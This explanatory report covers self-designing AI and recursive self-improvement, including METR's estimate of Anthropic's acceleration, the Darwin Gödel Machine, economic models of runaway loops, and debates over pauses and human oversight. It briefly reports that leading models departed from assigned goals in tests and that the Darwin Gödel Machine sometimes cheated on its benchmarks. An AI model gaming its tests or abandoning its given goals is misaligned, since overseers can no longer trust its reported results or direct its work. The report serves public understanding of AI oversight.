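# Whether to build increasingly autonomous, self-designing AI: benefits, risks and societal trust

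## What a self-designing machine is and what is being decided

A self-designing machine is an AI system or robot that changes its own design or designs its successor. Mathematicians and computer scientists have written about such machines since at least the 1960s, for most of that time as a thought experiment. The question now is whether to build them, and above all whether to build versions that need less and less human direction.

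The question became practical in 2026 because of what the newest models can do. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer (2026) lists programming, mathematics, research, using software tools and working coherently over long periods. He also ran a small test as an ordinary user, asking an AI system to train a large language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude) from scratch. It did so after a single instruction, and when he asked for improvements, it tried a series of them without him having to do any of the work. The resulting model was poor, which is unsurprising given how little computing power an ordinary user gets.

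AI companies have far more computing power, and they have begun to use AI in this way. In this process, usually called recursive self-improvement, AI helps to build better AI, which then helps to build the next version. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, is probably improving its models at around twice its earlier rate, according to *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a US non-profit that tests AI systems. But people still direct the work. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research institute RAND, found no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors.

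### Two scales of autonomy

Autonomy is the extent to which a system chooses and carries out steps without a person deciding or approving them. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes five levels, based on how much the model, rather than the people who wrote or use the software, determines what a running program does next. The paper illustrates each level with a line of code. Everyday products fit the levels roughly as follows.

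| Level | What the model determines | A familiar system | Who is in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | An email program that displays a summary the model wrote | The person |
| Router | Which ready-made path the program takes | A helpline that sends a caller to billing or to repairs | The person over how functions work, the system over when they run |
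| Tool call | Which tool runs, and with what inputs | A voice assistant that sets a ten-minute timer | The person over what the functions are, the system over how they run |
| Multi-step agent | Whether to continue, and with which step | A travel assistant that searches, compares and books until the trip is complete | The person over which functions exist, the system over the rest |
| Fully autonomous agent | New code, which the system also runs | A coding assistant with no limits on what it may write and run | The system |

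Mitchell and colleagues define the top level in two ways. In their table, they describe it as a model that creates and executes new code, which already covers the system in Conitzer's test. In their argument, they use a narrower definition, under which a fully autonomous system writes and executes code "beyond predefined constraints". Conitzer's system falls outside this definition because it worked inside an environment that its developer had restricted. Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody should build systems without such constraints, because risks to people grow as people cede more control.

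*AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) uses a three-level scale from a 1990 work by Zeigler on intelligent control. A level-one system achieves objectives set by someone else, as a thermostat does. A level-two system also adapts to changes in its surroundings, as a self-driving car that learns from experience would. A level-three system develops its own objectives. No household product is built to do that, but the paper cites tests in which leading AI models departed from the goal they were given. It defines full autonomy as level three without responsible human oversight, and rejects it permanently because some of the reasons against it will still apply as the technology matures.

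Mitchell and colleagues' scale classifies systems by who controls the steps, while Adewumi and colleagues' scale classifies them by who chooses the goal. A program told to raise its own score on a programming test, and free to rewrite any part of itself to do so, would be at or near the top of Mitchell and colleagues' five-level scale. It would be no higher than level two on Adewumi and colleagues' scale, because a person chose the test. A developer could therefore accurately describe the same system as almost fully autonomous or as firmly under human direction.

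### Three activities that share a name

People speak of self-design in at least three settings, and the differences matter for the decision.

One kind of self-designing machine is a program that edits its own code. The purest example is the Gödel Machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that it rewrites itself only when it can prove mathematically that the change will raise its expected utility, meaning its average success at its goal. Such a proof is almost never possible for real software. Researchers now have the program make a change, run tests, and keep the new version if it scores better instead, as the Chinese technology writer 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 (2026) describes in *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？* ("How does AI 'teach itself'?"). The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding program, works this way.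 A self-editing program may change the model itself or only what Ren and colleagues call the scaffold, which is the instructions, memory, tools and control logic around the model. Changes to the scaffold are typically quicker to make and easier to undo.

In the second setting, AI does research for the next model. The running system writes code and carries out experiments that produce a different model with different internals, but it does not rewrite itself. Anthropic reported that by May 2026 Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase. Most of the public argument in 2026 concerns this setting. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the critic Eryk Salvaggio (2026) asks what the "self" is in such a process. Something has to supply the signal that separates a good change from a bad one, and in his view a model cannot yet generate equally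 good signals for every part of its own design.

The remaining case comes from robotics, where engineers evolve bodies and controllers together. They begin with a population of designs, each describing a body and the program that moves it. They test the designs in a simulator and score each one with a formula called a fitness function. The best designs pass on their features with random variations, and the cycle repeats over many generations. A precursor of this idea is John von Neumann's theory of self-reproducing automata from the late 1940s, which separated the machinery that builds from the description that it copies and can vary. The robot designs improve over generations, by a standard that an engineer set beforehand, but no individual robot redesigns itself.

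In all three activities today, people still set the goals, tests and budgets. 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 notes this about current self-improving AI, and it is also true of the engineer with the fitness function. The dispute is about what happens when people stop setting them.

### Good's argument

The classic account of a self-designing machine comes from the mathematician I. J. Good. In 1965 he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

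The argument assumes that people can build the first such machine and that it will work on designing others. It treats design as thought alone, although AI research also needs chips, electricity and time for experiments to finish. It also assumes that the machines get better at finding improvements at least as fast as improvements get harder to find. If each generation brings half the gain of the one before, the total gain never reaches twice the first gain, and there is no explosion. Good's conclusion could still be right, but it depends on measurable facts about AI research that nobody could check in 1965. Salvaggio doubts one of them, arguing that recent progress is concentrated in tasks such as coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and need not carry over to the other abilities that research requires.

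### Weak and strong recursion

In November 2026 the policy writer Dean Ball distinguished between weak and strong recursion in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, and the distinction has since shaped the debate. He calls recursion weak when a technology is a key input into making more and better versions of itself. For example, Iron Age smiths used iron to produce more iron and stronger alloys of it, and railways carried the equipment and materials for laying further track. He calls recursion strong when a technology can plan and carry out the development of its successor autonomously. A strongly recursive railway would survey and build the next route without a railway company.

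Ball believes that strong recursion has never happened. He argues that even humans do not qualify, because each generation leaves its children more knowledge but does not design better brains for them. He defends weak recursion as an ordinary way that technology advances, and he wants laws to keep people in actual control of AI development. Ball works at OpenAI, which aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, so his employer has a stake in where the line between strong and weak recursion is drawn. He says the views are his own.

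Ball distinguishes the two by who specifies the tasks. METR measured Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks, and he suspects that human researchers very often specified them to pursue objectives that managers had chosen. That would be weak recursion, on a large and growing scale. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* fits this reading. It notes that human researchers remain in control and that much of the gain comes from using AI as a research assistant. However, METR also saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger part.

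The test becomes difficult to apply once AI proposes the tasks and people only approve them. Suppose an AI system suggests the research plan, designs the experiments, interprets the results and recommends the next model, while a manager signs off each stage. The manager formally makes the decisions, but Conitzer describes how people can gradually lose track of what is happening and let the process continue because the AI argues that it is safe. He compares them to a judge who must decide on bail and sees that an opaque program has labelled the defendant "high-risk". Experienced judges are already inclined to defer to such programs, even on a kind of case they know well. Engineers reviewing a design they could not have produced themselves would be in a weaker position. The volume of proposals adds to the problem, since a reviewer with 200 to get through in an eight-hour day has less than two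 and a half minutes for each.

Human approval affected the results of EURISKO, a program Douglas Lenat built in the early 1980s that modified its own problem-solving rules. According to Ren and colleagues, its success depended heavily on the user, who interpreted the output and pruned rules that led nowhere. One could ask whether an AI company's next model would be any different without its reviewers. This test is imperfect, because a reviewer who has had no reason to refuse so far may still refuse a dangerous proposal later. Even so, it comes closer to Ball's demand for control "in actual fact" than counting signatures does.

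There may also be no clear moment when weak recursion becomes strong. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the newsletter author thezvi makes this point about recursive self-improvement in general, but still finds it useful to speak of a stage when it has clearly begun. A law that forbids only the strong form would need some other way to specify when it applies.

### The options, and who chooses

There are four broad options. Developers can go ahead as fast as their money and computing power allow, go ahead under conditions, or delay, either for a fixed period or until safety research has caught up. Or governments can forbid the strong form while still letting people use AI as a research tool. These options overlap. Ball, for example, would permit weak recursion, require outside evaluators and audits at the largest companies, and use the law against strong recursion.

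"Under conditions" covers a wide range of positions. In October 2026 Conitzer joined a working group, at an event held by the AI safety non-profit FAR.AI, to list the conditions under which recursive self-improvement would make sense. One member declined to take part because he could not imagine any reasonable list. The others filled a spreadsheet. Some entries were concrete, such as fixing weaknesses in computer security. Others required a deep understanding of how to align more advanced systems, or make them pursue what is good for humanity. One condition was that the resulting AI should not take over most of the universe with space probes, and Conitzer does not think it was a joke.

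A more orderly proposal appeared in July in 虎嗅网's *当AI开始自己造自己* (2026) ("When AI starts building itself"), an article on a Chinese business site. It sorts the activity into five tiers:

- Ordinary research assistance needs no extra limits.
- Automatic optimisation towards a fixed goal must run in isolation, and the developer must keep logs.
- Systems that form their own hypotheses and change their own structure face limits on resources and compulsory outside testing.
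- Systems that do most of the research and development need a special licence and continuous audits.
- For complete self-improvement, the article would in principle ban unsupervised development, and allow experiments only with the highest level of security and a joint international assessment.

Grading of this kind avoids relying on a single cutoff between weak and strong systems, but someone must still decide which tier each system belongs to.

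Support for delay grew after METR's report. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano called for a pause until alignment and security are much better, and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already urged a slower pace in September. The Indian Express lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI among those who supported him, and President Donald Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang among those who disagreed. Christiano's pause would end when its conditions were met, whereas Adewumi and colleagues would keep their ban on full autonomy whatever progress researchers make.

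For now, companies in the United States largely make the choice themselves. The Trump administration has encouraged them to police their own safety, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework, a leading federal guide, is voluntary. It is also one of a group of frameworks that, according to The National Law Review's *When AI Runs Itself*, mostly assume a human can observe, evaluate and intervene. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* finds broad agreement that self-designing systems need a new kind of oversight, but no agreement on its form.

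Self-policing means that a company judges whether it has reached its own limits. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that the company had by then crossed its own early-warning threshold. Outsiders can do little to settle the matter, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its acceleration study. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes the work harder to check, but said that publishing the details could show other developers how to go faster. That is a serious reason, but withholding the evidence leaves the people who would live with the consequences dependent on the judgement of those who profit from going ahead.

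### Known risks and unknown odds

Whoever decides will lack the numbers that usually guide decisions about danger. A car insurer does not know which customers will crash this year, but it can estimate how many will from long records of similar drivers. This is a known risk, which the insurer can price, and competent people who look at the same records will arrive at similar figures. Uncertainty in the stricter sense means that no such records exist and informed people disagree about the odds. If Ball is right that strong recursion has never happened, there are no past cases from which to estimate the odds.

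Forecasters offer probabilities, but these express personal judgement and can shift quickly. After METR's report, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project moved his median date for an AI system able to take over AI research from around 2030 to 2027. thezvi read the same report and still thought the chance of such a system in 2027 was below 50%. Lifland's colleague Daniel Kokotajlo had estimated a roughly 4% chance of the acceleration that then took place.

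Suppose a project would bring a gain of 10 but might cause a loss of 1,000. If the chance of the loss is one in a thousand, the expected loss is 1 and the project looks attractive. If the chance is one in twenty, the expected loss is 50 and the project looks reckless. With a known risk, one could look up the right probability, but with self-designing AI the answer depends on whose estimate one trusts.

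Conitzer thinks a deeper difficulty is that people picture different outcomes. The process might fizzle out. If it takes off, some imagine a much stronger version of today's AI that remains mostly inside computers. Others expect AI that runs factories and robots but reasons in ways people can follow. Still others expect AI whose way of seeing the world is beyond human understanding. He suspects that his working group could not agree on conditions because its members were guarding against different futures.

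## How AI systems take part in building their successors

In one turn of the self-improvement loop, an AI system might propose a way to train language models on fewer chips. It writes the code, tries it on a small model and compares the result with that of the old method. If the new method does better, the developer uses it to train a full-sized model. The developer then gives that model to its own researchers, and it starts on the next proposal. The loop speeds up only if the new model is better than the old one at this kind of work, not just at unrelated tasks such as writing poetry.

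### The loop in a small program

The Darwin Gödel Machine, the self-editing coding program mentioned earlier, is small enough to follow step by step. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, started with a single coding agent, a program that uses a language model to read, write and run code. It had two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. They kept it simple on purpose, so that any improvement would be easy to see. This agent was the first entry in an archive, where the system stores every working version it produces. Each turn then goes as follows:

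1. The system picks a parent from the archive. It favours versions with high scores and versions that have produced few offspring so far, but every version keeps some chance.
2. The parent analyses the logs of its own test attempts and proposes one new feature.
3. The parent writes that feature into its own code, which produces a new version.
4. The new version attempts ten programming tasks. Versions that look strong go on to a longer test.
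5. If the new version runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive. Otherwise the system discards it.

By design, a new version does not have to outperform its parent to be kept, because a program that builds only on its best version can get stuck. For example, a version with a mediocre score may contain an editing tool that becomes valuable several generations later, once another change makes use of it.

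Zhang and colleagues ran 80 turns on each of two tests. The system's score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, which tests whether a program can resolve problems in existing software projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The system had improved its own editing tools and added a way to manage long inputs and a form of peer review for its solutions.

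They also compared the full system with two reduced versions. In one, the original agent made every modification, so its descendants never used their improvements to make the next change. In the other, the system kept no archive and always built on its latest version. Both did worse. The first comparison matters more here because it suggests that the improved versions had become better at making improvements, which a self-improvement loop requires.

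However, the machine changed only the scaffold and skipped the most compute-intensive step, training the language models inside it. Zhang and colleagues say that a system of this kind could in principle rewrite its own training code and train a new model, but they left that for later because of the computing power required. The machine also could not change the rules for choosing parents or keeping the archive, and people chose the tests. Higher scores are meaningful only if the tests are sound, and the machine sometimes cheated on them.

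### The loop inside a frontier laboratory

Frontier laboratories, the companies that build the most capable models, train them in two main stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. In reinforcement learning, it practises tasks and receives a score for each attempt. Existing models can help with both stages by writing the training code, preparing data and running small experiments before the company commits to a large one.

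Anthropic tests each new model on one part of AI development by asking it to make a piece of training code run faster. According to Tom's Hardware, Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. On the hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks, Claude's success rate rose from 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026. Tom's Hardware notes that nobody has audited these figures and that Anthropic published them days after filing to sell shares to the public.

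AI companies use their newest models internally before releasing them. The Indian Express lists three unreleased Anthropic models whose training finished in July, August to September, and September to October 2026. A company can therefore complete more than one round of using a model to help build its successor while its customers are still using an older model.

It is harder to tell how much this speeds up research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each contributed eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Line counts do not measure the quality of code, and programming is only part of research. Thomas Kwa, in a post listed in METR's *Notes*, argues that under standard economic assumptions an eightfold increase in code would still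 mean that individual researchers were more than twice as productive.

Controlled trials have found much smaller effects, though with older tools and in a different setting. METR (2026) reports that in early 2025, open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they used AI. When some of the same developers took part in a later study, they took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less. Both later estimates are compatible with no effect. METR believes the true gain could be much higher, because the study missed some of the developers and tasks that AI helps most. But it also found that developers' own estimates of their speed can be quite unreliable, and much of the evidence from inside the laboratories consists of such estimates.

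### METR's measurement of Anthropic

METR's November 2026 study avoids some of these problems by measuring how fast the models improve rather than how fast people feel they are working. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) ("Anthropic has not put the brakes on AI"), METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They saw test scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and internal surveys, and held about 15 interviews.

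The central measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one number. In the passages that thezvi quotes from the report, METR estimates that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Taking all its evidence together, METR estimates that progress is about twice as fast as it was from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

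METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not cause Anthropic's acceleration. Its best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, though Infobae stresses how uncertain this number is. On the simplest reading, if the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI contributed 0.8 of that increase, and Anthropic's pace would be about 1.2 without the extra help.

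Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025, according to METR. For example, a new training method can speed up progress even if people invented it. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI, the research group behind the original index, found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures. It attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer.

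METR's understanding, as quoted by the Utah news site KSL, is that AI cannot yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training. However, Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that suggest this could soon change. METR also concluded that Anthropic's public risk report in August understated the acceleration.

The measurement has several weaknesses, most of which METR acknowledges. The index covers well-specified tasks with answers that are easy to check, and models may be improving more slowly at everything else. Progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster than it was. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results between 1.1 and 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a news summary of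 the report. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. This may be because the index had underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

Even without the redactions, outsiders could not repeat the calculation from public models alone. METR's figure includes newer models that Anthropic has not released, which makes it higher than the estimate of 1.7 that Anthropic had published with its Haiku 5.5 model. thezvi notes that someone looking only at public models could still argue that there was a single jump with Mythos and no other change in pace.

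METR gave little weight to the most dramatic figure, an estimate by Anthropic staff in informal Slack polls that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. People answer such polls quickly, and a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same amount. If AI makes staff 12 times as fast at 55% of the work on a new model and no faster at the rest, the total time falls only by about half. The staff estimate of 12 can therefore be correct even if the measured acceleration is 2.

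METR's estimate might also be too low as a guide to the coming year, because progress could speed up again if AI takes over more research tasks.

### How much the AI does alone

Anthropic has published a graph of the part Claude plays in its AI research and development. In a guest post on the blog Noahpinion, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam notes that the company's models collaborated on or led more than 90% of the tasks but completed none autonomously. In his view, they still need skilled people to set the direction and correct them when they go wrong.

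The writer Benjamin Todd, whom thezvi quotes, extended the trend in Anthropic's internal data and concluded that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might come close to automating it by the end of that year. His projection assumes that the remaining work is about as easy to hand over as the work Claude already leads, which seems doubtful because people tend to delegate the easy parts first.

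Naam reports more modest figures from OpenAI, whose models completed 86% of research tasks without help when the task would have taken a person less than 15 minutes. If a project consisted of 20 such steps and nobody corrected the errors, all 20 would succeed only about 5% of the time. Agents sometimes catch their own mistakes, so they would do better, but long projects remain much harder than short ones. The typical length of task that the models completed 80% of the time was about 15 minutes over the first seven months of 2026, and July was no better than the average.

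On METR's coding tests, by contrast, Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% success rate on tasks that take people three hours. Naam takes the gap as evidence that real AI research is at least ten times harder than the tests suggest, though he acknowledges that the tasks are not the same. Progress could also be hidden if OpenAI's researchers hand over harder problems as the models improve, because the success rate may then stay flat.

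### When the loop would speed itself up

A company that doubles its pace could stay at the new pace for years without starting a runaway process. The acceleration sustains itself only if each improvement makes the next one come faster, even when the company adds no researchers or chips.

Economists have a standard way to express this condition. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) apply Charles Jones's 1995 model of innovation to AI. Let S be how efficiently software turns computing power into ability, and let C be the amount of computing power. By one measure, S has risen about 700-fold since 2019, based on the fall in the time needed to train a model to the standard of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model.

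In Jones's model, human researchers produce the improvements. Under full automation, AI does their work, and the amount of research it can do depends on S × C, because better software gets more research out of the same chips. The percentage rate at which S grows is then proportional to

(S × C)ᵃ ÷ Sᵇ

The exponent *a* measures how much faster progress becomes when more research goes on at once. If *a* is 1, twice the research brings twice the progress. If it is lower, some of the extra work is wasted, for example because two teams test the same idea. The exponent *b* measures how quickly improvements become harder to find as the software gets better.

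The expression simplifies to Cᵃ × Sᵃ⁻ᵇ, so with C fixed, growth speeds up only if *a* exceeds *b*. For example, if *b* is 0.75 and *a* is 1, every doubling of S raises the growth rate by about 19%, and after ten doublings software improves more than five times as fast as at the start. If *a* is 0.5 instead, every doubling lowers the growth rate by about 16%, and after ten doublings it is less than a fifth of what it was. AI does all the research in both cases, so full automation alone is not enough for the explosion that Good predicted.

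History gives some reason to doubt that the condition will hold. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required ever more research effort. Cunningham and colleagues cite studies that find the same for software and AI algorithms when people do the research. It is unclear whether AI's contribution is large enough to offset this growing need for effort.

Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate how close AI is to a self-sustaining acceleration today, when people still do part of the work. They calculate that each extra point on the index would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9% since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, a 9% gain per point compounds to about 2.4 times the original productivity, compared with about four times at 15%. The 9% estimate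 relies on reports of how much AI speeds up engineers, so it would be too high if engineers exaggerate. But Cunningham and colleagues find that the effect has been growing, and they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

Naam is much more sceptical. He estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, whereas the figures of 15% and 9% imply less than twice as strong. He expects AI to improve itself autonomously at some point, but doubts that this would lead to runaway superintelligence without a major conceptual breakthrough. He also admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he may be doing the same.

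Both estimates put the loop below the threshold, but they date from September 2026, before METR published its findings from inside Anthropic. thezvi, writing afterwards, thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. The gap between the estimates matters for policy. If the loop must become ten times stronger to reach the threshold, there may be time to watch it grow, but if it needs to be only 1.7 times stronger, a few good models might be enough.

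The exponents may also change over time. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a loop could pass the threshold, speed up for a while and then slow down when a necessary input runs short. Even a short burst could matter a great deal if it produced systems that nobody had prepared for.

### What could hold the loop back

The most obvious constraint is computing power, which AI research needs to run the AI researchers, test their ideas and train the final model. Better software can get more out of the same chips, but only up to a point, so ten times as many AI researchers would not produce ten times as much progress without more computing power. Companies can buy more chips, and more still if AI increases their earnings, which adds a second feedback loop through the economy. Cunningham and colleagues note that electricity, capital or slower economic growth could limit this, and that algorithmic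 progress has so far depended on a growing supply of computing power.

The need to run experiments may limit progress more than the number of chips would lead one to expect. Some ideas that work on a small model fail on a large one, and finding out can require a long and expensive training run. If AI gets better at choosing which experiments to run, it will need fewer of them, but if it mainly produces more ideas, they will have to wait for the same machines. Cunningham and colleagues describe this as a question of how far ability can substitute for experimental compute, and the answer directly affects *a*.

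*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the loop with three quantities: how much a better model helps subsequent research, how quickly further improvement gets harder, and how long a gain takes to speed up research. With the same gain per cycle, a laboratory that needs two months to train, check and deploy a model would improve its models much faster than one that needs six, because it could complete six cycles a year instead of two. Safety testing takes up part of that time, so a company under pressure to speed up the loop has a reason to cut testing short.

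METR saw no evidence that a shortage of computing power, experiments, data or new algorithms would seriously hold Anthropic back in the next 12 months. It was not confident in this conclusion, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information. According to thezvi, Anthropic removed the analysis of these bottlenecks from the public version, so outside experts cannot tell whether METR missed any.

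Judgement is the hardest bottleneck to measure. On the coding and mathematics tasks that Salvaggio had in mind, a computer can mark the answers, so AI can practise millions of times without waiting for a person. A decision about which research question is worth six months of work is much harder to mark. Cunningham and colleagues account for this by separating narrow abilities, such as doing well on tests of AI research, from the broader ones that most valuable work requires. The narrow abilities could improve quickly while the broad ones improve slowly, and good research may require some of the broad ones.

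Public discussion tends to focus on engineering ability. In *The five most important debates in AI right now*, the journalists Lee and Thompson (2026) list four conditions that must hold for recursive self-improvement to be near. AI must write better code every few months, move from narrow tasks to open-ended ones, take over more of the engineers' work without a loss of quality, and produce work that researchers rate above that of the best human coders. All four concern engineering, so a system could meet them and still be poor at deciding what to build.

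Even in programming, work that passes a test may not be good. METR found that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, the version of the benchmark on which Zhang and colleagues measured the Darwin Gödel Machine. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also report, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. A laboratory that relies on automatic tests can develop new models quickly, but it risks building each one on changes that an expert would have rejected. If experts check every change, development can move only as fast as their reviews.

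## What researchers and companies hope to gain

The case for building self-designing AI starts from the idea that AI research feeds into almost every other kind of research. A better artificial researcher could work on batteries, vaccines and its own successor. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, who wrote Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, expect that such systems could bring "enormous good for the world", for example in science and healthcare, according to The Dialog's *Catholic expert commends Anthropic for global call to slow down AI*. They also warn that people could lose control of the systems. Other supporters hope for economic growth, better safety research, and an advantage for the country or company that builds such AI first.

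### Clune's case for AI that generates AI

In *AI-GAs* (2019), the computer scientist Jeff Clune proposed using an algorithm to produce general AI, meaning AI roughly as smart as people or smarter. In what he calls the manual approach, people invent the components of an intelligent system and then work out how to combine them. An AI-generating algorithm would instead have to learn for itself how to arrange a network, what rule the network should use to learn from experience, and which tasks it should learn from. For example, a simulated robot that has mastered flat ground gains little from more of it, so the algorithm would have to give it slopes and later stairs.

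Clune's practical reason for pursuing self-designing AI is that, in machine learning, learned solutions have tended to replace hand-designed ones. If the same happens to the design of AI, letting computers learn the design may be the fastest approach. He also has a scientific reason, which is to find out under what conditions a simple algorithm could produce something like human intelligence, as the fairly simple process of Darwinian evolution did. He would consider this worth studying even if the manual approach succeeded first.

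Evolution shows that such a process can work, but not how much computing power it would need or whether people could control the result. Clune discusses safety and ethical problems specific to his approach, and he calls for a research programme. A university group could run small AI-generating algorithms in closed simulations and learn much of what interests him. His scientific argument therefore supports such experiments better than it supports automating a frontier laboratory. The argument from speed does apply to frontier laboratories, but only if reaching advanced AI sooner is good.

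### Faster science and medicine

In September 2026 Amodei told the United Nations that AI could soon bring "profound progress" against diseases that have afflicted people for thousands of years, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). The best evidence so far comes from mathematics, where experts can check a result without waiting for a clinical trial. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) suggests that the benefits could spread to medicine, engineering and other fields that depend on mathematics.

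One of the most convincing results concerns the unit distance problem, which is to find how many pairs of points can lie exactly one unit apart among a given number of points on a plane. Mathematicians had long believed that arrangements based on a square grid were close to the best possible. An OpenAI model found an infinite family of better ones, in which the number of pairs grows as a higher power of the number of points. According to OpenAI's *model disproves discrete geometry conjecture*, external mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper explaining it. OpenAI had not trained the model specifically for mathematics, so its abilities may carry over to other sciences.

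In October 2026 OpenAI published results on a much larger scale. It had given an unreleased model roughly 4,000 problems and released the results it judged significant enough as 722 manuscripts, in 372 groups of related papers, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI says that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, considers this unverified until other people can use the model and repeat the results.

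Much of the mathematics also remains unchecked. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results come with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. People have to check the rest by reading the arguments. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because a sign error in one also affected the other two, and it revised 14 more, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 number theory manuscripts, considered seven relevant and found only one that was formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) ("An error forces OpenAI to withdraw three mathematical studies").

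Sutherland expects most of the proofs to be correct or fixable and some to contain possibly serious errors, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) ("OpenAI publishes 700 AI mathematical works amid errors and questions"). He also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems the model failed to solve. Without them, outsiders cannot tell which kinds of problems are still too hard for it.

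Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the statement in the code, but people still have to check whether that statement matches the one in the paper. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge examined OpenAI's September solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow, and found that the Lean code does not correspond to the paper. Hansen thinks the code contains a valid but different solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), an outside survey of the October release, lists which results came with Lean files, but its mathematical review did not include building and fully checking them.

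A correct proof may have little practical use. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) points out that engineers use mathematical theories and equations but rarely need the precise statements of theorems. He thinks the Navier-Stokes solution teaches little about real fluids. Other results could matter more. For example, OpenAI also claims to have disproved a hypothesis about how fast any algorithm can solve certain problems, which Hindustan Times links to computational biology and database management.

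Biology is closer to medicine, but the evidence there is weaker. In September Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered an unusual enzyme system in the DNA of viruses, and Amodei suspected it could be a new mechanism for editing genes. Anthropic's biologists had asked Claude for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 950 agents searched a database for 21 hours, picked out 3,500 examples and narrowed them to 20. Anthropic says this kind of analysis can take an experienced scientist weeks to months. But its researchers do not yet know what the system does, and they have not published the work in a peer-reviewed journal.

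Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, says his team had studied the same system for four years and made the key discovery more than a year earlier. The team had not published it, but had shared important findings with Claude while using it to write code and draft manuscripts. Mestre worries that Anthropic used this information to train later models. Anthropic denies training Claude on user transcripts and says its biologists have no access to them. If Mestre is right, Claude may have repeated something it learned from his team, but if Anthropic is right, Claude found in a day something that specialists had considered worth years of study, which would be impressive even though they found it first.

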